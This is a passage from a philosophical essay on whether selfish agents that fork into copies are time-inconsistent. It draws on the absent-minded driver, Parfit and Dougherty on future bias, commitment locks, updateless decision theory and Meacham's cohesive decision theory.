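Armstrong later decided that both prices were right, for different kinds of selfishness. In the 2017 version of his paper on anthropic decision theory, he names the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and either is equally likely to be the one who exists on heads. A "physically selfish" Beauty doesn't care what happens in a world that contains only Snow White. A "psychologically selfish" Beauty cares, on heads, about whichever of them exists, since they are psychologically identical. For a ticket that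 pays on tails, their expected gains are:

- **Physically selfish:** ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x), which is positive if x < 2/3
- **Psychologically selfish:** ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), which is positive if x < 1/2

So the apparent disagreement about probability may be about whom to care about. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* attributes a general form of this view to updateless decision theory, under which agents follow the policy that looked best before they observed anything. Dai wasn't sure the view was right and asked where such preferences were supposed to come from.

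Suppose there is a gnome in each room where one of the egoist's copies will wake up, and each gnome serves only its own human. If that human turns out to be the chooser, the gnome will advise taking the 1 unit, as it had planned all along. Like Ruth and Omar, the gnomes don't reverse, but only because neither gnome ever planned to have its own human give. The egoist, unlike either gnome, had both copies ahead of it, so it did want the chooser to give.

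### A driver who can't tell where he is

Learning where one is can also seem to upset a plan even when nobody's interests conflict. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver sits in a bar planning his trip home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must take the second exit off the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and he is so absent-minded that at either one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

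He can't plan to do different things at intersections he can't tell apart. If he plans to exit, he will do so at the first one and get 0, so he plans to keep going and get 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks there is an even chance that it is the second. Exiting now seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4, or 2, so he wants to change his plan. He knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, so he hasn't learned anything new by arriving at one.

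Letting him toss coins doesn't remove the problem. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that choosing the best plan for a forgetful agent amounts to maximising a polynomial. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p². This is largest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3, so he should plan to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection. Under this plan he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so at any given intersection he should be 60% sure that it is the first. But if he then recalculates the best probability to use from there on, he finds that he should exit with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3.

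Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any inconsistency here. They argued that at an intersection the driver can decide only what to do there, and should take his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he will exit one time in three at the other intersection. Then exiting now is worth

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

If he continues and this is the first intersection, he expects ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1, or 2, from the rest of the trip. If it is the second, he gets 1. So continuing is worth

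0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reviewed this and several other responses. Most led back to exiting one time in three, for different reasons, and one led to exiting five times in nine. They saw no compelling reason to assume that a driver who changes his mind can't also change what he will do later, and said they were still confused about how to resolve the paradox. More recent work has kept looking for ways to make the driver's choice on the road agree with his plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) considers two, each pairing a rule for forming beliefs with a theory of choice. Under both, the agent has no reason to depart from the best initial plan when it comes to act.

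This search is reasonable because the driver's preferences over final results never change, which is why Piccione and Rubinstein stressed that his was not a standard example of time inconsistency. In the bar and at both intersections, he ranks home above the motel and the motel above the disastrous area. So he passes the outcome test, and if his plan seems to get worse on the way, it makes sense to check his reasoning.

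Manfred's ten strangers can run into a similar problem if they stop being selfish. In the puzzle he adapted, the deciders care only about the total donated to charity. Suppose the total is $100 for "yea" and $700 for "nay" on heads, and $1,000 for "yea" and $700 for "nay" on tails. Beforehand, "yea" is worth $550 and "nay" $700, so they plan to say "nay". But a decider who is 90% sure of tails might value "yea" at $910, more than the $700 for "nay". She would be wrong to credit herself with the whole donation on tails, because nine people bring it about together. If she counts a ninth of it, "yea" is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1,000/9, or $110, and "nay" is worth $140, so she should stick to the plan.

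Neither remedy works for the chooser. It knows which copy it is, so it has no beliefs about that to correct. The other copy makes no choice, so the chooser has no other choice to take as given and no one to share credit with. Taking is worth 1 to the chooser, and giving 0.

Game theorists sometimes treat copies as they treat the driver. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, point out that someone can run an agent several times in the same environment, for instance to test an AI in simulation before trusting it with real tasks. If one copy doesn't know what another knew, game theorists can model all the copies as a single forgetful player. But each player in these games has a single utility function over the game's possible endings. Copies that share a goal fit this definition, and so does the driver. Dai's chooser and the other copy rank the two possible endings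 in opposite orders, so a game between them needs two players.

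## How does it compare with wanting to win?

Two chess players both follow the rule "I want to win", but they want different people to win. Nobody calls either of them inconsistent. If copies A and B are opponents in the same way, it may seem unfair to call A inconsistent for wanting the whole pot.

But A disagrees with the agent it came from as well as with B, while a chess player doesn't disagree with her earlier self. The woman playing White wanted White to win before the game and still does, so she passes the outcome test, and so does her opponent. We have to change the chess example to make it more like a fork.

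### An athlete who changes teams

In June 2024, rain stopped a baseball game between Toronto and Boston while Toronto's catcher, Danny Jansen, was batting. Toronto traded him to Boston in July. When the game resumed in August, another Toronto player finished Jansen's turn at bat while Jansen caught for Boston. According to the Associated Press's *Double-duty Danny Jansen plays for both teams in one MLB game* (2024), he was the first major-league player to appear for both teams in the same game.

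Suppose Jansen wanted "my team" to win in both June and August. In June he ranked "Toronto wins this game" above "Boston wins this game", and in August he ranked them the other way round. Like the present-biased man, he fails the outcome test although his rule is the same. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes people whose values do change, such as a woman who wanted for years to be a musician, then lost all interest and took up particle physics. She would need new words to say what she wants, whereas Jansen could still say he wants "my team" to win.

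Few people would criticise Jansen for this. Part of an athlete's job is to want his current team to win, and in June he would presumably have agreed that anyone playing for Boston should try to beat Toronto. So an agent can fail the outcome test without doing anything we would ordinarily criticise.

### A player who will be both opponents

Suppose someone tells Vera, a chess player, that a machine will fork her tonight. Tomorrow one copy will play White against the other. Vera hates losing, so she values a win at 1, a draw at 0.7 and a loss at 0. If she averages over her copies, the rankings are as follows:

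| Who is ranking | White wins | Draw | Black wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, before the fork | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The copy playing White | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| The copy playing Black | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

Vera wants a draw, but each copy would rather win. With the pot, only A reversed the earlier agent's preference for sharing, because only A could end up with everything. Here both copies reverse, because either could win. (If Vera valued a draw at 0.5, as tournaments score it, she wouldn't care who won, and there would be no preference for a draw to reverse.)

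The copies may still carry out Vera's plan. Chess players can agree to a draw, and she might plan for her copies to do so on the first move. If they are evenly matched and would otherwise play until one of them won, playing on is worth 0.5 to each, so both would prefer the draw. White has a reason to refuse only once its position is good enough. The copies therefore fail the outcome test as soon as they exist but might never fail the plan test.

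Vera seems to be the only one of these players who had a stake in both sides and then changed her ranking. But Jansen might also have had a stake in both sides if he had seen the trade coming.

If he had been sure of the trade, and wanted to be on the winning side when the game ended, he would have favoured Boston from the start and never changed his ranking. If he had thought the trade only possible, he would have had a stake in both sides, but in different possible worlds. In June he would already have ranked "I am traded and Boston wins" above "I am traded and Toronto wins", so hearing of the trade would only have told him which possibility was actual. If both clubs had promised him a bonus for winning, he would have had a stake in both sides in the actual world, but he would still have had both in August.

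To have both features, Jansen would have to care in June about his time with both Toronto and Boston, and then stop caring about his time with Toronto by August. He might want each set of teammates to remember him as a winner, but later lose interest in what his old ones think. That is possible, so the claim that only Vera has both features is too strong. Still, Jansen would stop caring about a past part of his own life, while the copy playing White stops caring about someone who is sitting across the board.

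| | Does one agent rank the same outcomes differently at two times? | Did the earlier agent have a stake in both sides? |
|---|---|---|
| Two opponents | No | No |
| Jansen | Yes | Only if he cared about both parts of his career |
| Vera | Yes, if her copies count as the same agent as her | Yes |

Jansen has the first feature more clearly than Vera does. Almost everyone would agree that he is the same man in June and August, but Parfit, for one, would deny that either copy is Vera.

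### Different aims for different people

Parfit calls a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. "Try to win" is agent-relative. So is the self-interest theory, on which each person should make her own life go as well as possible.

An agent-relative theory can be what Parfit calls directly collectively self-defeating, meaning that if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person's aim is certain to be worse achieved than if nobody had. In Dai's case, only one copy could choose between taking 1 unit of pleasure and giving the other copy 2. Suppose instead that both copies have this choice and neither can influence the other.

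| | B gives | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives** | 2 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A takes** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever B does, A gets one more unit by taking, and the same is true of B. So two selfish copies both take and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each by giving. This is a prisoner's dilemma. (Chess with tournament scoring can't produce one, because the two players always share a single point.)

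Parfit argued that the self-interest theory doesn't fail by its own standards here. Under the theory, each person should do what is best for himself, and each copy does that by taking. It doesn't follow that people who act on the theory will do best as a group. Parfit allowed that if self-interested people were choosing a code to teach in schools, they should, by the theory's own standards, vote for some version of morality instead. But a theory about what is rational for each person doesn't have to work as a code for everyone.

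He also pointed out that ordinary morality can be self-defeating in the same way, even when no one is selfish, because it tells parents to give priority to their own children.

This is a good defence of A and B against the charge that their shared rule sets them against each other, but it is less clear that it helps with the earlier agent. Parfit argued that the self-interest theory can't be directly self-defeating within one person's life, because it gives that person the same aim at all times, that his life go well. A fork changes the aim, since the earlier agent's covered the lives of both copies and A's covers only its own. Each copy can therefore do the best it can by its own aim while the earlier agent's aim is achieved less well than it might have been.

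He found this pattern in another theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever best achieves his present aims. His example was his own untidiness. At any moment, he would best achieve his present aims by not wasting energy on tidying, but never tidying meant he achieved less later. He didn't think this made the theory inconsistent. Under it, someone can have most reason to do today what he will have most reason to undo tomorrow, just as under the self-interest theory one person can have most reason to do what another has most reason to undo. Neither theory contradicts itself about what is rational for a given person at a given time.

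If that is right, a selfish rule can put an agent in conflict with its own copies without being contradictory, but the agent still fails the outcome test.

### Partial between people but neutral between times

Parfit also objected that the self-interest theory is "incompletely relative". It allows me to favour myself over other people, but not to favour the present over the rest of my life.

The objection develops a remark by the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He thought that if an egoist can ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, one can equally ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater future one. "I" picks out one person from many, much as "now" picks out one time from many, and someone deciding what to do is asking "What should I do now?" Parfit concluded that if a reason can apply to only one person,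 it can also apply to that person at only one time, so we should either be neutral about both people and times or allow partiality about both.

He noticed that "here" works the same way. If a person could be in several places at once, he wrote, it wouldn't be enough to ask "What should I do now?" He set this case aside because nobody can be in more than one place at a time.

A selfish agent about to fork is in a similar position. It has one body today, but the question "What will happen to me tomorrow?" may have two answers. Before the fork, it is neutral between its two future copies. After the fork, each copy favours itself. One could bring a similar charge against this agent, that if the difference between the two copies matters so much after the fork, it should have mattered before.

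The agent has a reasonable answer, which Parfit considered on behalf of the self-interest theory. Every later time in my life will at some point be "now" for me, but other people "will never be a me for me". He granted that this had some force. Before the fork, the agent can look ahead to either copy's life much as people look ahead to their own futures. After the fork, A can look ahead this way to its own life but not to B's. The same principle, to care equally about whatever continues one's own life, therefore makes the agent neutral between the copies beforehand and makes A partial to itself afterwards.

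This explains why the agent draws the line where it does. Someone who still found the line arbitrary could remove it in two ways. A could be neutral between the two copies, and would then share the pot. Or the agent could be allowed to favour the present as well as itself. A could then keep everything, but the earlier agent would have been free to ignore both copies unless it happened to care about them. So even if Parfit's charge succeeds, we still don't know whether the earlier agent or A had the right attitude to B.

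### Wanting pain to be over

People's attitudes to their own past pain are closer to the fork than any of the games. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he needs an operation that must be done without anaesthetic. Patients are made to forget it afterwards. A nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but she can't remember which. He would much prefer to have had the ten-hour operation, and he thinks most people would too.

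Philosophers call this future bias. *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) uses a similar case to show how this bias changes an agent's rankings. On Monday, a patient learns that she will have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour operation on Thursday. She will forget the operation for several days afterwards. If she cares only about pain still to come, she counts the hours as follows.

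| When she compares them | Four hours on Tuesday | Two hours on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 2 |

On Monday she hopes to have the Thursday operation, but on Wednesday she hopes she had the Tuesday one. She could say "I prefer my pain to be over" on both days, but her ranking of the two operations has reversed. Dougherty says that economists would call her preferences "time-inconsistent".

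This patient has both features we looked for in the games. She is one person throughout, and on Monday she had a stake in both Tuesday and Thursday. But by Wednesday, any pain she had on Tuesday is over, whereas B still has a life to live when A stops caring about B.

Future bias also seems to depend on whose pain it is. Parfit imagines an exile who hears that his mother faces months of terrible pain before she dies. The next day he learns that the message had the timing wrong and she has already suffered and died. Parfit thought he would be nearly as distressed as before, although he could remember his own worst pains without distress. The preference that stays fixed therefore depends on whether the pain is "mine" as well as whether it is still to come.

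He also described an imaginary man, Timeless, who lacks the bias. When a nurse tells Timeless that his ten-hour operation was yesterday, he stays as gloomy as before, because the pain is just as much a part of his life. Parfit thought we would be happier if we were like Timeless, especially near death, when we could enjoy looking back on our lives as much as we once enjoyed looking forward to them. But he denied that an attitude is irrational just because it is bad for us, and he expected most people to find it hard to believe that it is a mistake to feel relieved when pain ends.

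### Two pills and an extra minute

Dougherty argued that future bias can lead people to a sure loss if they also dislike risk, even though nobody can move pain into the past. He assumed that such people will always accept at least slightly more expected pain to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes.

In this version, she has an equal chance of getting either of two courses of treatment. The early course causes four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, while the late course causes three hours on Thursday. On Monday she is offered a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late course. On Wednesday, when she doesn't know whether she had surgery the day before, she is offered a pill that will lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if she is on the early course and shorten it by 30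 minutes if she is on the late course.

| Pain still to come | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, with no pills | 5 h | 3 h |
| Monday, after the first pill | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Wednesday, after the first pill | 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Wednesday, after both pills | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |

On Monday, the early course is the worse one. The first pill halves the gap between the two courses and adds only one minute of expected pain, so she takes it. By Wednesday, Tuesday's four hours no longer count and the late course is the worse one. The second pill narrows the gap without adding any expected pain, so she takes that too. Whichever course she is on, she has one minute more pain on Thursday than she would have had without the pills.

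She can foresee this and still not avoid it. Refusing the second pill on Wednesday won't undo taking the first, and on each day she prefers to take that day's pill whatever she does about the other one. As Dougherty points out, the patient on Monday and the patient on Wednesday are in a prisoner's dilemma.

A fork can produce the same kind of loss. Suppose A is due to get 80 units and B 20, and the agent and its copies have the square-root utility from the running example. Before the fork, a dealer offers the agent a trade that takes 10 units from A and gives B 9. After the fork, the dealer offers A a trade that gives it 9 units and takes 10 from B.

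| Trades accepted | A gets | B gets | Value to the earlier agent (average) | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 20 | 6.71 | 8.94 |
| Only the first | 70 | 29 | 6.88 | 8.37 |
| Only the second | 89 | 10 | 6.30 | 9.43 |
| Both | 79 | 19 | 6.62 | 8.89 |

The earlier agent does better by accepting the first trade, whether or not A will accept the second (6.88 against 6.71, or 6.62 against 6.30). A does better by accepting the second trade either way. So they accept both trades, each copy loses a unit, and the dealer gains two.

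But the same dealer could do this to a family. Suppose a mother cares equally about her two daughters, and the elder cares only about herself. The mother accepts the first trade on their behalf, and the elder daughter accepts the second. Both daughters lose a unit, though neither the mother nor the elder daughter has changed her mind. So two people who are each consistent can still produce a sure loss because their preferences conflict. Such a loss counts against the agent and A only if they ought to act as one.

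### Is future bias irrational?

Dougherty saw four ways to respond to the pills. We could say that being vulnerable to this kind of loss isn't irrational, that future bias and risk aversion are irrational only in combination, that risk aversion is irrational, or that future bias is irrational. He hesitantly chose the last. He found it hard to believe that anyone could be indifferent between a root canal that had just ended and one about to start, but he couldn't find a non-circular reason for the bias.

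*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps* defends the bias with the second response. It points out that preferences can be harmless separately and harmful together. It is fine to prefer apples to oranges, oranges to pears, or pears to apples, but not all three at once. Someone who is future-biased and doesn't mind risk won't fall for the pills, and it is hard to see what we should criticise in them.

The paper also reports a version of the experiment with 75 philosophy students. About half took the first pill, slightly fewer took the second, and 19 took both. Taking one pill didn't make a student significantly more likely to take the other. The paper treats taking the second pill as a sign of future bias, but this may miss some future-biased students, since those who didn't mind risk would gain nothing from the pill. The results still suggest that many people would avoid this particular trap.

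Philosophers still largely disagree about future bias. Dougherty's *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015) argues more firmly against it, claiming that we must trade pains and pleasures against other goods at a fixed rate, whether the experiences are past or future. Yu's *Time Biases and Rationality* (2025) partly defends both future bias and the preference for getting good things sooner. Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025) finds serious weaknesses in most of the major arguments on both sides.

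Podgorski also describes a man who dislikes pain on Mondays more than pain on other days, whether the Monday is past or future. His ranking never changes, so he passes the outcome test, but his preference still seems odd. Podgorski suggests that the case against every kind of time bias may depend on the case against this one. If so, any problem with future bias can't be that it makes people reverse their rankings.

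Dougherty does think the reversal matters. Someone who is liberal when young and conservative in middle age has also changed her preferences, but she no longer endorses the old ones. A future-biased person endorses both her Monday preference and her Wednesday preference, because she thinks each is right for its day. Dougherty suggests that a person who lasts through time should act cohesively on preferences that she endorses throughout. A selfish agent about to fork seems to be in the same position as the future-biased person, since it may approve of both its own wish to share and A's wish to keep everything. But Dougherty concedes that this demand weakens the more we think of a person at different times as different agents, because nobody has to bring her preferences into line with someone else's. It is easier to think of A and the agent it came from as different agents than to think of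 a patient on Monday and Wednesday that way.

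## Does wanting to bind one's copies show an inconsistency?

An agent that foresees a conflict with its copies can try to prevent it. Suppose somebody offers the agent in the running example, before the fork, a lock that forces A to split the pot equally. Without the lock, A will keep all 100 units, which the agent values at 5. With it, each copy gets half of what remains after the agent pays for the lock. The agent comes out ahead if that half is more than 25 units, since the square root of 25 is 5. It would therefore pay almost half the pot to stop A from keeping everything, as A will want to do.

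Some writers define dynamic inconsistency by the wish to bind one's later choices. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, in some cases, it would strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. The agent about to fork seems to fit this definition, because it would commit to sharing, but in the moment A keeps everything.

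### Who would want a lock?

The commitment definition is closer to the plan test than to the outcome test, because it depends only on choices. The agent with linear utility fails the outcome test, but it doesn't care how its copies split the pot, so it would pay nothing for a lock. Copies that give 60% of their concern to themselves and 40% to each other also fail the outcome test, but they share this pot without a lock.

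An older definition of dynamic inconsistency, in the LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency*, is a disagreement between an earlier and a later self about what the later self should do. In the wiki's example, someone decides on Tuesday that if she buys whisky in Wednesday's sale, she shouldn't drink it before the weekend, however tempted she is. On Wednesday she buys it and drinks it immediately. The wiki contrasts her with someone who says on Tuesday "I don't want to go swimming today" and goes swimming on Wednesday. This isn't a conflict, because "today" meant Tuesday.

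A is more like the whisky drinker than the swimmer, even if A's preference differs from the earlier agent's only in what "I" refers to. Before the fork, the agent had a view about what A should do with the pot and would have paid to enforce it, whereas the swimmer had no view on Tuesday about swimming on Wednesday.

The commitment definition also applies to people whose rankings never change. In an example from the Alignment Forum, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If he does steal, revenge would only leave her worse off, so she will let it go. She would like to commit to revenge beforehand, because Bob wouldn't steal if he were sure she would retaliate. Throughout, Alice ranks no theft first, unpunished theft second and theft followed by revenge last. She wants the commitment for its effect on Bob, whereas the agent about to fork wants the lock for its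 effect on A. Only the forking agent's wish involves a disagreement between the one who commits and the one who later acts.

The timing of the chance to commit also matters. Suppose A and B wake up without knowing which of them is which, and each can bind itself, but not the other, to share the pot if it turns out to be A. The two leading decision theories differ on what a selfish copy should do. Under causal decision theory, an agent should compare the effects of its acts. A promise has no effect if the copy is B, and lowers its utility from 10 to 7.07 if it is A, so each copy refuses to promise. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should compare the utility it can expect given each act. The copies are so alike that each can expect the other to choose as it does. Promising is then worth 7.07 and refusing 5, so both promise.

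The Alignment Forum describes the same split in counterfactual mugging, if we think of the predictor as copying the agent in order to predict it. An agent that reasons causally would commit itself to paying before the predictor makes the copy, but not afterwards, even if nobody has yet seen how the coin landed. So a selfish agent of this kind loses its wish to bind its own conduct at the fork itself, before either copy learns anything. (Each copy would still welcome a lock that somebody else put on A, as long as it didn't know which copy was A.)

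### Would a selfish agent choose to stay selfish?

A lock on one pot solves only one problem. An agent that expected many forks might prefer to change its values so that its copies would share without locks. An agent is reflectively consistent if its present values and way of deciding give it no wish to replace them. The first problem Dai lists in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* is that indexical values are not reflectively consistent.

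*Where do selfish values come from?* describes three designs for a selfish agent and argues that only the one with a fixed description of the person the agent favours is reflectively consistent. An AI whose values changed with its observations would see that it could best serve its current values by freezing them.

Whether A shares the pot depends on when the agent thinks of freezing its values. If it freezes them before the fork, both copies go on caring about both, and A shares. If A is the first to think of it, after the fork, A freezes a concern for A alone, and B gets nothing. A's values then give it no reason to start caring about B again, though it may want to change them before the next fork. So the agent that fails Dai's condition here is the one before the fork, which disapproves of what it is about to become.

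Dai thought people had another option, because they judge their way of deciding by something he called "normativity" or "philosophy" as well as by its own standards. A person might conclude that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and rewind her values to an earlier state. If A rewound its values to the moment before the fork, it would share the pot. But it is hard to say how far to rewind. An agent of this design cared about everyone before its first observation, so rewinding that far would remove its selfishness entirely. Dai also considered keeping the supposedly irrational way of deciding, perhaps because one values having a way of deciding that isn't too alien. He didn't choose among the three options.

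A commenter on his 2023 post imagined an even earlier point, when agents have just woken up and haven't yet looked at the world or at their own utility functions, which are in sealed envelopes in front of them. Each agent could promise to cooperate with every agent that ever starts out this way, and would probably expect to gain by it. An agent bound by this promise would not later kill another such agent in its sleep for five dollars.

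If commitments that an agent would once have made count against its later choices, this argument implies that complete strangers should be generous to each other, just as copies should. But in the fork, an earlier agent exists and wants to bind its copies, whereas nobody has ever waited to find out what their own values would be. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni similarly objects to arguments that appeal to what an earlier self would have wanted when no such self existed.

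Another commenter on Dai's post suggested that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy could follow the original's interests. This would be selfish in the everyday sense and might also be reflectively consistent. A second commenter doubted that there is always a well-defined original. Even where there is one, the proposal has the odd result of preventing disagreement over the pot by making the copy unselfish. If B has the original body, the earlier agent wants B to have everything, and A, which has the same values, hands over all 100 units.

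The second comment was that values without any "I" in them can also be reflectively inconsistent if the agent revises its probabilities as it learns. Someone who wants money only for charity would commit to paying in counterfactual mugging, then refuse after seeing tails, because paying could no longer help the charity. In the fork, though, indexical values do seem to be the source of the inconsistency, since an agent that wanted both copies to do well would share the pot without any lock.

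### A utility function with no place for "me"

Updateless decision theory, or UDT, is an attempt to design agents that never need to bind themselves. Dai first described it in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An ordinary agent observes something, revises its probabilities and picks the act that now looks best. A UDT agent works with whole policies, where a policy specifies an act for each thing the agent might observe. In a simplified version of the notation in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, it follows the policy π that maximises

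E(u | the agent follows π),

where u is its utility function and the expectation uses the probabilities it had before it observed anything. It can still respond to what it sees. "Take the umbrella if it is raining" is a policy, and a UDT agent that follows it will look out of the window.

Dai pictured the world as a computer program that contains the agent's decision procedure. The utility function assigns numbers to the ways the whole program might run. A complete run, like an outcome, specifies what A gets and what B gets, but not which of them you are. A selfish rule like U(x, i) also needs a standpoint, which u does not take as an input.

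Dai wrote in 2023 that UDT "solves" the problem of indexical values only by implicitly assuming, through its type signature, that the agent has none. A type signature specifies a function's inputs and outputs. Dai put "solves" in quotation marks because people do seem to have indexical values.

Suppose a UDT agent's utility function is the sum of its copies' utilities, √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts that copies A and B receive. The policy "share if I see that I am A" is worth 14.14, and "keep everything if I see that I am A" is worth 10. After the fork, A sees that it is A and shares. A knows that it holds the pot, just as a selfish copy would, but this knowledge doesn't change its utility function.

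Dai has pointed out that a UDT agent can value its copies differently, provided the difference is fixed for all time and doesn't depend on what the agent observes. If it gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, sharing is worth 7.07 and A keeping everything is worth 8, so A keeps the pot, as the earlier agent wanted, and B agrees that it should. UDT rules out only the selfish agent's weighting, which gives A one-half before the fork and 1 afterwards.

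### Is the dispute only about values?

One reader of the debates over these theories argued that the disagreement is about values. Theories like UDT behave as if an agent valued all its copies equally, while causal decision theory behaves as if the agent cared only about the copy it finds itself to be. If so, the dispute over which theory is more rational is mostly about words.

Dai partly agreed. He thought the difference in values seemed to explain why many people find UDT counterintuitive. But he denied that the rest was semantics, because an agent with indexical values would have an incentive to get rid of them as soon as it could modify itself. He wasn't sure what else followed from that.

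His answer shows that the question matters in practice to the agent before the fork, which would give up nearly half of the pot for a lock. It is less clear that his answer gives A any reason to share. Discussing another problem, Dai considered someone with indexically selfish values who would have liked to bind herself but never did. She could say that, because she made no binding commitment, it is now rational for her to look after herself. Dai didn't know how to reply to her unless somebody could show that her values were wrong.

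Some selfish agents may also not want to stop their copies from being selfish. One participant in these discussions asked how an agent could coherently want A to care only about A and B only about B, since it should want both to care about whatever it cares about. Another answered that the agent might want its future versions to be free to follow their own preferences, or might not think the change worth the effort. Either is possible, but the agent in the running example would have to value its copies' freedom very highly to turn down a lock that took little effort.

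### Paying for a lock and paying to break it

An agent that wants to bind its copies may also be open to exploitation. Suppose the lock costs 10 units, taken from the pot, and forces the copies to take 45 each. The agent buys it because it values 45 units at 6.71 and an even chance of 100 at 5. After the fork, the seller offers to break the lock for another 10 units. A accepts because it will then hold 80 units instead of 45.

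| What happens | A gets | B gets | Value to the earlier agent (average) | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 100 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| The lock holds | 45 | 45 | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| A breaks the lock | 80 | 0 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

Without any trades, A would have had 100 units and B none. Now A has 80 and B still has none, which the earlier agent and A both rank below the no-trade outcome. The locksmith could have charged much more. The agent would pay almost 50 units for the lock, leaving about 25 for each copy, and A would then pay almost 25 to break it, bringing the total paid to nearly 75 of the original 100 units.

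This works only if the agent fails to look ahead. An agent that expects A to break the lock won't buy it, because buying is then worth 4.47 and not buying is worth 5. It will still pay 10 for a lock that A would leave alone, for instance because breaking it costs more than 45 units. It will even buy a lock that A may well break. If the chance that A finds a willing locksmith is q, buying is worth 6.71(1 − q) + 4.47q, which is more than 5 if q is below about 76%.

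DiGiovanni, who defends the view that what is rational for an agent at a time doesn't depend on its earlier plans, makes the general point that an earlier self can refuse an offer that looks good in the short term if it predicts what its later self will do. This may not help when a dealer offers one trade before the fork and another after it, as in the version of Dougherty's pills with copies, because the earlier agent can do better by accepting the first trade whatever A does about the second. Even if the agent refuses the lock, the conflict still leaves it worse off, because it gets 5 instead of the 6.71 that an unbreakable lock would have given it.

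DiGiovanni also argues that a sure loss of this kind results from the decisions of two agents, neither of whom controls the whole sequence. A family can suffer such a loss, as the mother and her elder daughter did with the dealer. Suppose a father has 100 units to leave and cares equally about his selfish son and his niece. The son will inherit everything unless the father arranges otherwise, so the father pays a law firm 10 units for a trust that will give each of them 45. After his death, the son pays the firm 10 units to dissolve the trust and keeps the remaining 80.

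With square-root utilities, every number in the table also applies to this family, but nobody would call the father or son inconsistent. The locksmith's profit therefore proves only that the one who buys the lock and the one who breaks it want different things.

Wanting to bind one's copies does not by itself show an inconsistency. People also want to bind tenants, employees and heirs, which shows only that they expect those people to make choices they would not like. The commitment definition doesn't count these people as inconsistent, because it concerns an agent's commitments about its own choices. To apply it to the fork, we must already have decided that the copy's choice is the earlier agent's own.

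### When a rule recommends its own replacement

Philosophers have also asked whether an agent's need to bind itself counts against the rule it uses to make decisions. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses the Satan's Apple puzzle. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece gives Eve utility equal to its share of the apple, but if she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, and with it 10 units of utility. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so taking it always seems better. Eve takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10, or −9.

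Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the puzzle, blamed Eve's inability to bind herself rather than her rule, because she would do well if she could bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces. Meacham replies that this only means she would do well in a different situation, one with more options. Some rules would save her even without binding, so we can hold the result against hers. By this reasoning, one can't defend a selfish agent merely by saying that it would do well if it could bind its copies.

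But Meacham makes an exception for agents who expect their utilities to change. Someone who now values only the happiness of sentient beings may expect to care only about money later. She would rather her later self kept promoting happiness than maximised expected utility according to its new utilities. This doesn't count against maximising expected utility, because her later self will be applying the same rule to different utilities.

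Whether the exception for changed utilities covers the fork depends on how we describe A. If a utility function ranks outcomes, A's differs from the earlier agent's, so the exception applies and the wish for a lock doesn't count against the agent's rule. If the agent has one function throughout, U(x, i), and merely learns that it is A, its utilities haven't changed and the exception doesn't apply, even though its rule recommends following some other rule. The claim that A's preference stayed the same was supposed to clear the agent of inconsistency, but it makes the agent's wish for a lock harder to excuse.

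Meacham also constructs a rule, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do. In one version, the agent judges whole strategies by its initial probabilities and initial utilities. In another, it uses its current utilities and its best estimate of its initial probabilities. The two versions recommend the same choice for Eve, whose utilities never change, but they can recommend different choices for A if we treat the moment before the fork as the initial one.

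| How we describe A | Using initial utilities | Using current utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Its utility function now counts only A | Share (7.07 against 5) | Keep everything (10 against 7.07) |
| It has one function, U(x, i), throughout | Share (7.07 against 5) | Share (7.07 against 5) |

In the bottom row, A has to judge the strategies as if it still had an even chance of being B, so it shares the pot under both versions. In the top row, a rule designed to honour the commitments an agent would have made can still let A keep the whole pot, because A applies the rule with values the earlier agent didn't have.

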